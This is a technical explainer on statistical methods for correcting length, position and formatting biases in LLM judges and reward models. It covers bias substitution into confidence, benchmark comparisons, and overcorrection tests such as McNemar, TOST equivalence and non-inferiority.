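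On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate of the picked answers fell for two reward models and rose for two others. A within-prompt correlation can also reflect real differences in quality, so an increase shows that the calibration changed which answers the model prefers, but not whether the new preferences are worse.

One remedy is to subtract each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the line. In the example, this makes every score zero, so the slope is zero and the evaluator deducts nothing. The method requires several answers to each prompt. It also does not separate bias from quality, because the longer answers to a prompt may really be better.

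### How removing a length bonus changes other features

In the calibration example, the correction distorted the length preference itself. A correction can also remove a length bonus exactly and still change other features of the answers a model learns to write. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with a simple model in which each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, all measured in standard deviations from the average. The reward is

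$$r=a\cdot\text{length}+b\cdot\text{confidence}+w\cdot\text{quality}$$

Training raises the reward but penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting behavior, and β is the strength of that penalty. Let ρ be the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers, and σ the correlation between length and quality. If the three features follow a normal distribution and confidence is unrelated to quality, the averages after training are

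$$\text{confidence}=\frac{b+\rho a}{\beta},\qquad \text{quality}=\frac{w+\sigma a}{\beta}$$

Removing the length bonus sets a to zero, which changes average confidence by −ρa/β and average quality by −σa/β.

Suppose long answers tend to contain more hedging (ρ = −0.5) and more useful content (σ = 0.3), and let a = w = β = 1 and b = 0.5. With the length bonus, training leads to an average confidence of 0 and an average quality of 1.3. Removing the bonus raises confidence to 0.5 and lowers quality to 1.0. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the length bonus had been counteracting it by favoring long, hedged answers. Quality falls even though the correction removed only the bias, because the bonus had also favored answers with more useful content.

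The outcome depends on the starting model, as the table shows for the same reward and the same correction.

| Length–confidence correlation ρ | Length–quality correlation σ | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

A benchmark that scores a fixed set of answers gives the same result in all four cases, because its answers do not come from the starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. The paper's plots of samples drawn from the model illustrate the formulas but are not evidence about real reward models.

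There is some evidence that scores on a fixed set can mislead. The paper cites an experiment by Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest language model when used for reinforcement learning.

### A length penalty in training

To test the effect in practice, Lamparth, Fein and their coauthors trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. The table shows how the results changed as the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points.

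| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

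How it caused them is less certain. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that the training pressure moved from length to confidence, which tends to raise reward models' scores. But hedging takes words, so a penalty on tokens would discourage it even if confidence had no effect on the scores. Shorter answers may also leave out reasoning that a small model needs to get the facts right, which could explain the 15-point drop in accuracy better than the 0.04 rise in confidence can. The researchers also chose the penalties instead of estimating them from the reward model's length bias, so the higher ones may have been overcorrections.

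Correcting one feature does not necessarily shift another that is correlated with it. The same researchers analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt. The GRPO runs showed no statistically significant change in sycophancy, even though this correlation suggested that a length penalty might increase it.

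The researchers also reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning. None of the works reported enough to rule out that the bias had shifted to another feature, and none measured confidence in the answers a model gives after training or selection. It is therefore unclear how often such shifts occur.

### Position corrections that leave length bias

Prompted judges can have a similar problem when an evaluator corrects for position but not for length. Xu and colleagues tested judges on a pool of 30 Moon overviews, five of them fully correct, and measured the share of those five that each judge ranked in its top five. Across five judges with a length bias, this top-5 recall averaged 0.61 both without correction and after an order swap with a majority vote. Regressing the scores on length and ranking by the residuals raised it to 0.85.

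The comparison is somewhat unfair to order swapping. The uncorrected ranking already used every pair in both orders, so most of the position bias had canceled out before the swap. The result shows that length bias caused most of the remaining errors, but swapping could still help an evaluator who would otherwise judge each pair once.

A strong length bias can make a judge look less affected by position than it is. Suppose a noiseless judge compares two equally good answers, adding 1.0 in log-odds to the longer one and 0.8 to the one shown first. The longer answer's log-odds are 1.8 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so it wins in both orders. Removing the length bonus changes these to 0.8 and −0.8, so the winner now depends on the order, even though the position bias hasn't changed. Evaluators should therefore measure the flip rate again after correcting for length.

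### Changes in formatting bias

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured how corrections aimed at one bias affected others. To test for formatting bias, he gave judges the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, then scored each judge by the share of its verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Some preference for Markdown may be reasonable, since it can make text easier to read. But on 30 of the pairs, two people chose Markdown only 57 percent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time.

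The table shows how three strategies changed these scores. The combined strategy swaps the order of the answers, prompts the judge to reason step by step, and has it rate each answer on five criteria.

| Strategy | Effect on formatting bias | Effect on length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Order swap | Changes of at most 0.06 | Changes of at most 0.16 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Claude from 0.68 to 0.49, Gemini Pro from 0.76 to 0.60 | No consistent reduction across judges |
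| Combined | Claude from 0.68 to 0.73, Gemini Pro from 0.76 to 0.74, Llama from 0.40 to 0.35 | No consistent reduction across judges |

The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but Claude's formatting bias also rose by 0.05. That increase could be noise, since only five verdicts in a hundred would have to change from a tie to Markdown to produce it. Still, the gain in agreement did not come from a weaker preference for Markdown.

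The changes in length bias after an order swap are also hard to interpret. Soumik used the tie rule, and a tie counts as no preference for length, so the score can move toward zero even if the judge still favors longer answers just as much.

### Correcting several features together

If correcting for one feature leaves the effect of another unchanged or strengthens it, an evaluator can correct for several at once. Xu and colleagues fitted length and position in a single model and reached a top-5 recall of 0.85, the same as with the length correction alone. Adding position did not improve recall because the data contained every pair in both orders.

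Fitting length and position together matters more when the order is unbalanced. If the longer answer comes first in most pairs, a regression without a position term will attribute part of the bonus for the first answer to length, and the evaluator will then deduct too much for length. Including position solves this problem as long as the order varies enough to separate the two effects.

To correct for length and formatting, Xu and colleagues used LLMBar and GPT-4o-mini to fit a regression that predicts the human verdict from the judge's score and the differences in word count and Markdown. Agreement with people rose from 58 to 86 percent on the Neighbor subset and from 63 to 80 percent on the Manual subset, both designed to mislead judges. It fell from 94 to 93 percent on the Natural subset. The correction was trained on human verdicts, so these results do not show that an evaluator could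 achieve the same without trusted labels.

The result on Neighbor is also less impressive than it looks. People preferred the longer answer in only 13 percent of those pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer would agree with them about 87 percent of the time. The regression may have learned mainly that people prefer shorter answers on this subset. Such a correction would fail on requests that need a long answer.

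Adding features also makes each coefficient less certain when the features are correlated. If length and the number of lists have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3 times what it would be with no correlation. Suppose the true bonuses per standard deviation are 0.5 for length and 0.1 for lists, but the regression estimates 0.2 and 0.4. The total deduction is still right for an answer one standard deviation above average on both. But an answer that is one standard deviation above average only in length keeps 0.3 of its unfair bonus, and one that is above average only in lists loses 0.3 too much.

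More data can reduce that uncertainty, but the corrected scores still lose whatever part of quality the features predict. Adding a feature can never reduce this loss and can increase it. If length alone predicts 10 percent of the variation in quality, and length plus the number of worked examples predicts 30 percent, adding the second feature triples the loss.

Fitting terms for length and position can lower recall when the judge is unbiased, even if a prior limits the coefficients. In a simulation of this case by Xu and colleagues, adding the terms lowered top-k recall from 0.86 to 0.79.

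An evaluator who can rewrite the answers could avoid some of these problems by producing four versions of each one: terse and elaborated, each with and without Markdown. Length and formatting are then uncorrelated, but the rewrites must be equally good, as with two versions. Each added feature doubles the number of versions, and the design provides no information about features the evaluator did not vary.

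## Statistical tests that detect overcorrection

An evaluator can test for overcorrection with two sets of answer pairs that were not used to fit or choose the correction. The first set contains matched pairs, which differ in length but not in quality. The second contains ordinary pairs with trusted labels, split by whether the better answer is longer or shorter.

The table lists four tests for a judge that originally favored long answers. Each has a null hypothesis, a claim that the evaluator rejects only if the data would be improbable under it. The second and fourth tests each have their own margin Δ, the largest difference the evaluator is willing to ignore.

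| Test | Pairs | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Matched | The corrected judge does not favor shorter answers | The correction went too far |
| Residual bias | Matched | The net preference for one length is Δ or more | The remaining bias is smaller than Δ |
| Accuracy by length | Labeled, one test per group | The correction fixes and breaks verdicts equally often | Accuracy changed in that group |
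| Overall accuracy | All labeled | Accuracy fell by Δ or more | Any loss is smaller than Δ |

### Fixed and broken verdicts

McNemar's test, the usual choice for accuracy, compares two sets of verdicts on the same pairs. Let f be the number of verdicts the correction fixes and b the number it breaks. Under the null hypothesis, a changed verdict is equally likely to be a fix or a break. The statistic is

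$$\chi^2=\frac{(|f-b|-1)^2}{f+b}$$

and a value above 3.84 has a p-value below 0.05. Subtracting 1 is the continuity correction, which allows for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. The test assumes that the pairs are independent and the labels are right.

In an invented test with 400 pairs, the shorter answer is better in half and the longer answer in the other half.

| Better answer | Correct before | Fixed | Broken | Correct after | Statistic | p |
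|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 150 (75%) | 36 | 4 | 182 (91%) | 24.03 | below 0.00001 |
| Longer | 160 (80%) | 4 | 18 | 146 (73%) | 7.68 | 0.006 |
| All pairs | 310 (77.5%) | 40 | 22 | 328 (82%) | 4.66 | 0.03 |

An evaluator who saw only the bottom row would report a significant gain of 4.5 points and miss the loss of 7 points on pairs where the longer answer is better. The same correction would lower overall accuracy if the longer answer were better in more than about 70 percent of pairs.

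Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) show in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* how much a judge's measured accuracy can depend on the mix of test pairs. They tested judges that compare answers to questions about images and tend to favor the more informative answer even when it is wrong. The less informative answer was better in 32 percent of the original pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65 percent. When they raised that share to 50 percent, accuracy fell to around 55 percent.

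The accuracy gap after the correction is better evidence of overcorrection than the 18 broken verdicts, because even a perfect correction would break some verdicts that were right only because of the length bias. Before the correction, the judge in the example was 5 points more accurate when the longer answer was better than when the shorter one was. Afterward, it was 18 points less accurate in those cases than when the shorter answer was better, with a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from −25 to −11. This suggests that the correction reversed the bias, unless pairs with a better long answer are harder to judge.

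When few verdicts change, the evaluator can replace the formula with an exact calculation. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, the number of fixes among the 22 changed verdicts would be distributed like the number of heads in 22 fair coin flips, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 18 would be 0.004. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this exact test to compare judges.

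The test must account for the pairing. An evaluator who treated 310 and 328 correct verdicts as results from two separate samples of 400 would get a p-value of about 0.11 and fail to detect the overall gain. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise notes that, when planning an evaluation, a sample-size formula for independent samples does not fit a paired comparison.

The tests also need a rule for scoring ties. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik counts a verdict as correct only if it matches the human label exactly, so a tie counts as wrong when people preferred one answer. Giving half credit for ties would make a correction that produces many of them look better.

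### A signed test on matched pairs

Matched pairs remove the problem of unequal difficulty. Suppose the corrected judge picks the longer version in L of n matched pairs and the shorter version in S, and calls the rest ties. Its net preference for length is (L − S)/n. To test for reversal, the evaluator calculates

$$z=\frac{L-S}{\sqrt{L+S}}$$

and rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level if z is below −1.645. The test is one-sided because only a preference for shorter answers counts as a reversal here. For a judge that originally favored short answers, the signs are the other way around.

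Suppose a judge picks the longer version in 220 of 400 pairs and the shorter in 140. After the correction, it picks the longer in 160 and the shorter in 200, so its net preference goes from +0.20 to −0.10. For the corrected counts, z is −40/√360 = −2.11, with a one-sided p-value of 0.02, so the judge now favors short answers. An evaluator who looked only at the size of the bias would miss this reversal and conclude that the correction had halved the bias.

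Soumik's combined strategy moved Claude Sonnet 4's score on pairs of base answers and expansions from −0.12 to +0.14. The sign matters here because the size of the score hardly changed. However, with only 50 pairs, neither score is clearly different from zero unless most of the verdicts were ties.

The signed test assumes that the pairs are independent, that each version comes first equally often, and that the two versions are equally good. Researchers can check the last assumption with human ratings. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three annotators rated each pair on a five-point scale where 3 means equal quality. The average on every dimension was within 0.06 of 3. The lowest averages, 2.94 and 2.97, were for overall quality.

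### Why a non-significant bias may still be large

A test may find no significant bias because it has too little data. For example, if a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 65 percent of the time (a net preference of 0.30), an exact two-sided test on 20 pairs would miss this bias about three times in four.

The confidence interval shows which sizes of bias the data can rule out. Suppose a corrected judge picks the longer version in 206 of 400 pairs and the shorter in 194. Its net preference is +0.03 (p = 0.55), but the 90 percent interval runs from −0.05 to +0.11, so the judge could still favor longer answers by 11 points. GPT-4o's expansion score in *Judging the Judges*, −0.04 on 50 pairs, is even less certain. Soumik calls the judge essentially neutral, but assuming no ties, the interval would run from about −0.27 to +0.19.

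To show that a bias is small, the evaluator has to reverse the burden of proof and make a large bias the null hypothesis. The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST. With a net preference b̂ and a share of ties t, the evaluator concludes that the bias is smaller than Δ if

$$\frac{\hat b+\Delta}{SE}>1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\hat b-\Delta}{SE}<-1.645, \qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{1-t-\hat b^2}{n}}$$

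The first test rules out a preference of Δ or more for shorter answers, and the second rules out an equally strong preference for longer ones. Both tests pass exactly when the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. The method assumes that the pairs are independent and that there are enough of them for the estimate to be roughly normally distributed.

Running two tests does not double the risk of error, because a false conclusion requires both tests to reject, and each has an error rate of at most 5 percent (*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, 2026).

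*Inside the Unfair Judge* used the TOST equivalence test on its human ratings because a non-significant difference would not have shown that the texts were equally good. The margin was set in advance at 0.30 points on the five-point scale, and all eight comparisons passed. Passing still allows for differences smaller than the margin. Overall quality may have dipped slightly in one comparison, which had a p-value of 0.086 in the ordinary test for a difference.

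### How many pairs an equivalence test needs

A small margin requires many pairs. Suppose the true bias is zero and the judge calls no ties, so the standard error is 1/√n. To pass, the estimate must lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits. For this to happen 80 percent of the time, there must be another 1.28 standard errors on each side of zero. The margin therefore has to equal 2.93 standard errors, which gives

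$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With a margin of 0.05, the evaluator needs about 3,400 independent pairs. A margin of 0.10 requires about 860. If the true bias is 0.02 instead of zero, the 0.05 margin requires about 6,900 pairs, because the true bias is closer to one of the limits.

Evaluators with less data sometimes calculate the smallest margin at which their results would pass an equivalence test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such margins but treats them only as bounds on the effects that the data exclude. In one comparison with 20 observations, the estimated effect was 0.062 standard deviations, but the data excluded only effects of 0.262 or more. Calling that result equivalence would mean accepting whatever uncertainty the data left. The paper also warns that smaller effects can build up when a pipeline runs repeatedly, and that bounds from a single round do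 not limit the total. A developer who uses the judge to train successive models therefore has reason to choose a smaller margin.

Ties reduce the number of pairs required, but they can make the test too easy to pass. If half the verdicts are ties, the standard error falls by about 30 percent and half as many pairs are enough. A judge that calls every matched pair a tie passes, even if it would also call a complete answer and an incomplete one a tie.

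*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) illustrates this risk with a bias toward answers that contain citations. When two answers had the same content, strict prompts that required ties stopped the commercial judges from ever picking the worse-cited answer. The same judges still recognized clear errors with at least 93 percent accuracy. According to the paper, the risk lies in harder pairs, where both answers reach the right conclusion but one supports it more completely. Labeled pairs should therefore include answers that differ only moderately in quality.

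### Non-inferiority

A correction does not have to leave accuracy unchanged, since an increase is welcome. The evaluator needs a non-inferiority test, which rules out a loss of Δ or more but puts no limit on gains. If d̂ is the accuracy after the correction minus the accuracy before it, the correction passes when

$$\frac{\hat d+\Delta}{SE_d}>1.645, \qquad SE_d=\sqrt{\frac{(f+b)/n-\hat d^2}{n}}$$

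An equivalence test would be wrong here because it also fails corrections that help. *AltRA-Test* (2026) shows this problem in simulations of a test for whether an LLM judge could replace a human annotator. Judges that were better than the humans passed the original test 98.4 percent of the time, but only 3 percent with an equivalence rule.

Fein and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to check that removing the length direction from their reward models' internal states did not lower accuracy by more than 5 points. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent, and the test gave a p-value below 0.001.

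The result rules out an average loss of 5 points, but that is a weak guarantee. Fein and colleagues chose this margin because about 5 points separate the first and fifth reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, so a model could drop from first to around fifth and still count as non-inferior.

The average also doesn't show how much the models differed. Two of the Skywork models stayed within 0.1 points of their original accuracy, and the smallest lost 0.8 points. AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 79.8 to 77.9 percent, which would almost certainly fail a test with a 2-point margin. DeBERTa fell from 26.4 to 24.2 percent, but it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose, since a random choice among four answers is right 25 percent of the time.

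Other researchers have set narrower margins. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets a margin of 2 points before the results are known, the smallest it describes as measurable with 2,000 items, and recommends a smaller one where mistakes are serious. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 points, which is less than the smallest gain it found from moving to a larger model (5.2 points). It also reports that any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points would have given the same verdicts. Someone evaluating judges could likewise choose a margin smaller than the differences between the systems being compared.

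The number of pairs required depends largely on the margin. Suppose a correction changes 15.5 percent of verdicts, as in the 400-pair example, but has no effect on accuracy. With 80 percent power, a 5-point margin requires about 380 pairs and a 2-point margin about 2,400.

The evaluator should also run the non-inferiority test separately on pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter answer is better. In the example, overall accuracy rose by 4.5 points, so the correction passes with a 2-point margin. Where the longer answer is better, accuracy fell by 7 points, with a 90 percent interval for the change from −10.8 to −3.2. The correction fails there, and because the whole interval is below −2, the data show that the loss is larger than the margin.

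### Pooled correlations

A correlation between length and reward cannot replace these tests. The table compares two results from Fein and colleagues. The rank correlations are pooled over all RewardBench 2 responses, before and after the edit. The last column shows how much the unedited model's accuracy on school mathematics changes when the correct solution is verbose instead of concise.

| Reward model | Correlation before edit | Correlation after edit | Effect of verbosity on accuracy |
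|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.496 | −11.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.441 | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.305 | −13.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 | −7.5 |

Fein and colleagues classify the four newer models as overcorrected, yet all four have a positive pooled correlation. An evaluator who relied on the correlation would conclude that Skywork-Llama-8B still favors long answers and would deduct more for length, increasing the model's existing penalty on verbose correct solutions. Judged by the correlation, the edit also made all four models slightly more biased, even though it raised their accuracy on the verbose solutions.

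The two results are compatible because a pooled correlation also reflects differences in quality and differences between prompts.

Overlapping confidence intervals do not establish that a change is insignificant. Fein and colleagues infer from overlapping intervals before and after the edit that the correlation did not change significantly for the three Skywork models, but this ignores that both intervals come from the same responses. In Soumik's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people rose from 63.5 percent originally to 71 percent with the combined strategy. The intervals, 59–68 and 67–76, overlap, but McNemar's test on the same pairs gives p = 0.0003. One of the figures Fein and colleagues print for Skywork-Llama-8B is also wrong, because the interval after the edit, 0.256 to 0.298, does not contain the estimate of 0.305.

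### Several pairs from one prompt

All the formulas so far assume independent pairs. Ten matched pairs made from one prompt provide less information than one pair from each of ten prompts, because a judge that favors the longer answer in one pair will often do so in others from the same prompt. Similarly, showing one pair in both orders gives two verdicts but only one independent pair.

With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between results from the same prompt, the variance grows by the design effect:

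$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten pairs per prompt and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The equivalence test with a 0.05 margin then requires about 9,600 pairs instead of 3,400. In the McNemar example, a design effect of 2 would roughly halve the statistic for the longer-answer group, from 7.68 to 3.84, the threshold for significance.

The effect can be much larger. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment with 36 tasks and 13 runs of each, the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At the upper end, 468 runs contain about as much information as 38 independent ones. The paper concludes that more tasks would increase the power of its tests, but more runs per task would not.

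A bootstrap can account for this clustering without an estimate of ρ. The evaluator randomly draws as many prompts as the original sample has, with replacement, and keeps all of each prompt's pairs. The evaluator then recalculates the quantity of interest, such as the change in accuracy where the longer answer is better. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. Resampling individual pairs instead of prompts would make the interval too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups. For a before-and-after comparison, each resample must keep both verdicts on a pair together.

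### Mixed-effects regression

A regression can combine the two length directions in one analysis:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}=\alpha+\beta_1 C+\beta_2 L+\beta_3\,C L+u_{\text{prompt}}$$

C is 1 for verdicts after the correction and 0 for verdicts before it. L is 1 if the longer answer is better and 0 if the shorter one is. The last term, u, is a random shift for each prompt, included because some prompts are easier than others. If a prompt has several pairs, each pair also needs its own random shift, because it has verdicts from both before and after the correction.

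Without the random shifts, the 400-pair example gives β₁ = 1.22, β₂ = 0.29 and β₃ = −1.61. The correction raises the log-odds of a correct verdict by 1.22 when the shorter answer is better and lowers them by 0.39 when the longer answer is better. Any reduction in a preference for length helps one group more than the other, so a negative β₃ is not a sign of overcorrection. The gap between the groups after correction is β₂ + β₃ = −1.32. To test for reversal, the evaluator takes a gap of zero or more as the null hypothesis. As before, the conclusion depends on the two groups being equally difficult.

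Soumik's regression has a term for each correction and a random shift for each pair. It can show that a correction raised agreement with people, but because it has no term for length, it can't show that the correction harmed the judgment of long answers.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that a regression with random shifts also assumes the same correlation within every group, even if some groups contain nearly identical questions and others do not. It recommends comparing the regression's results with those from clustered standard errors, which estimate the variance directly from the data. If the two methods disagree, the regression's assumption is probably wrong.

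### Many comparisons

An evaluator may test several corrections on several judges and tasks. If 20 independent comparisons have no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 percent level is 64 percent. Holm's method limits this risk by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

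Soumik compared four strategies with the baseline for each of five judges, which makes 20 comparisons. In the regression, the two smallest p-values are below 0.0001 and the third is 0.0009, and all three meet their thresholds. The next smallest, 0.004, fails because it is above 0.05/17 = 0.0029. McNemar's test gives 0.004 for the third comparison, so only two survive under that test. The difference between the tests probably explains why the paper reports three surviving results in some places and two in others.

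The adjustment also makes real harm harder to detect. The loss of accuracy in the 400-pair example has a p-value of 0.006, which would not be significant after adjustment if it were the smallest of 20 p-values. An evaluator who reads "no significant harm after correction for multiple comparisons" as a sign of safety makes the same mistake as one who treats a non-significant bias as no bias.

The evaluator does not need to adjust for multiple tests if a correction is approved only when it passes every equivalence and non-inferiority test. A correction that should fail one of the tests has at most a 5 percent chance of passing it, so requiring more tests cannot raise the risk of wrongly approving that correction. An adjustment is needed if the evaluator tests many corrections and adopts any that pass.

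### Separate data for choosing and testing

Choosing the best of several corrections exaggerates its benefit. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 corrections that have no effect on accuracy, and random error shifts each estimated change by about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best correction will appear to gain 3.7 points on average. On a fresh test set, it would show no gain on average.

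The evaluator needs one set of prompts to fit the correction, a second to choose its strength, and a third to test the final version. Splitting by prompt matters because two pairs from the same prompt can share wording, subject and difficulty. Fein and colleagues split their prompts this way for the best-of-64 tests. Xu and colleagues use trusted labels to decide whether to apply a correction, so a final estimate of accuracy requires labels that were not used in that decision.

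A separate test set can still miss overcorrection if it contains too few pairs of one kind. On LLMBar's Neighbor subset, people preferred the longer answer in 13 percent of pairs, so a random sample of 400 pairs with the same mix would contain about 52 such pairs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* uses a common rule that the smallest effect detectable with 80 percent power is 2.8 standard errors. If the correction changed 11 percent of verdicts on those 52 pairs, as in the 400-pair example, the smallest detectable loss would be about 13 points. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends calculating the smallest detectable effect before running a test to decide whether the test is worthwhile. Here, adding pairs in which the longer answer is better would be more efficient than enlarging the whole sample.

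## What corrections gain and cost in accuracy

A length correction is worth applying if it fixes more wrong verdicts than it creates. That depends on the size of the deduction and on how closely the answers' quality is related to their length.

### The break-even point

In an invented example, a judge makes no random errors but adds 1 point to an answer's score for each standard deviation of length. Quality and length follow a normal distribution, both measured in standard deviations, and have a correlation of ρ. After a deduction of d per standard deviation, a bias of b = 1 − d remains, and the correlation between score and quality is

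$$r=\frac{1+b\rho}{\sqrt{1+2b\rho+b^2}}$$

The judge picks the better of two random answers with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

| Deduction d | Accuracy if ρ = 0 | Accuracy if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 83% | 80% |
| 2 | 75% | 65% |

Accuracy is highest when the deduction equals the judge's actual bonus, which is 1 here. An evaluator who estimates the bonus by regressing scores on length gets 1 + ρ. When ρ is 0, this estimate is correct, and deducting it raises accuracy from 75 to 100 percent. When ρ is 0.6, the evaluator deducts 1.6, which is too much, and accuracy falls from 85 to 80 percent.

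In that last case, the remaining bias of −0.6 is smaller than the original bias of 1 but does more harm. When better answers tend to be longer, a bonus for length often favors the answer that should win, while a penalty works against it. The regression leaves accuracy unchanged at a ρ of 0.5. Correction helps more when the judge's original bias is stronger, so this break-even point rises from 0.37 for a bonus of 0.5 to 0.63 for a bonus of 3.

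Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of a noisy judge selecting the best few answers from a pool. Their correction helped steadily less as the correlation between quality and length rose, and it began to hurt at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setting. This break-even point was 0.22 for a length bonus of 0.5 and 0.60 for a bonus of 3. It was also 0.22 in pools of 15 answers and about 0.5 in pools of 30 or 60. It stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 when they changed the priors, the spread of quality or the number of answers to select.

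They warn against using any of these values as a threshold for a new task. An evaluator without trusted labels could not apply one anyway, because the correlation between true quality and length is unknown.

### Benchmarks with opposite results

Real test sets fall on both sides of the break-even point. On LLMBar, correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people by 28 points on the Neighbor subset but hardly changed it on the Natural subset.

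On SummEval, where people tend to score longer summaries higher, correcting for length lowered top-k recall from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. Xu and colleagues also tested on Nectar, a dataset with seven answers to each prompt, ranked by GPT-4. Recall of the two best answers fell from 0.58 to 0.52. This drop may overstate the loss in accuracy, because GPT-4 itself favors detailed answers. If some of that preference is bias, a judge that becomes less biased can agree less with GPT-4.

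The contrast also comes partly from how the corrections were fitted. On LLMBar, a regression on human verdicts determined how much weight to give length. On SummEval and Nectar, the correction assumed in advance that quality and length are unrelated, which is false for those datasets. A regression fitted to human scores on SummEval could have preserved the credit for length. The losses are therefore evidence against correcting without labels, but not against every length correction on those datasets.

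### Recall across fifteen judges

Xu and colleagues also applied the correction to fifteen judges of the Moon overviews, which were designed so that elaboration was unrelated to quality. The table shows the share of the five fully correct overviews that each judge ranked in its top five.

| Judge | Pools | Uncorrected recall | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
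| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 to 3 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Five cheap judges gained 0.20 to 0.32, while most of the frontier judges gained nothing. Llama also improved on a different subject, with its recall rising from 0.46 to 0.72 on overviews of Python and basic algorithms.

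The pattern across judges is partly a ceiling effect, because a judge with perfect recall cannot improve. The correction could still make strong judges less accurate, despite the seven unchanged results. Every overview outside the true top five contained at least one false statement, so a small overcorrection might not have pushed a correct overview out of the top five. The same overcorrection could change the verdict between two answers closer in quality.

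The samples are also small. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant at the pool level. The exact test used by Xu and colleagues cannot produce a p-value below 0.063 with five pools or below 0.25 with three. Claude Haiku's apparent loss comes from one of 15 overviews. If the five biased judges are treated as the sample instead, the average gain is 0.24 (p = 0.0005).

### Order swaps and reasoning prompts

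In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared several strategies on 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 LLMBar pairs. The "reasoning" strategy prompts the judge for step-by-step analysis, and "combined" adds an order swap and a five-part rubric. Each figure is the percentage of verdicts that match the human label.

| Judge | MT-Bench: baseline / swap / reasoning / combined | LLMBar: baseline / swap / reasoning / combined |
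|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 66.7 / 66.2 / 65.5 | 83.5 / 76.0 / 83.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 58.8 / 65.2 / 69.5 | 74.0 / 70.0 / 87.0 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 66.5 / 65.4 / 65.7 | 73.4 / 62.3 / 76.4 / 65.3 |
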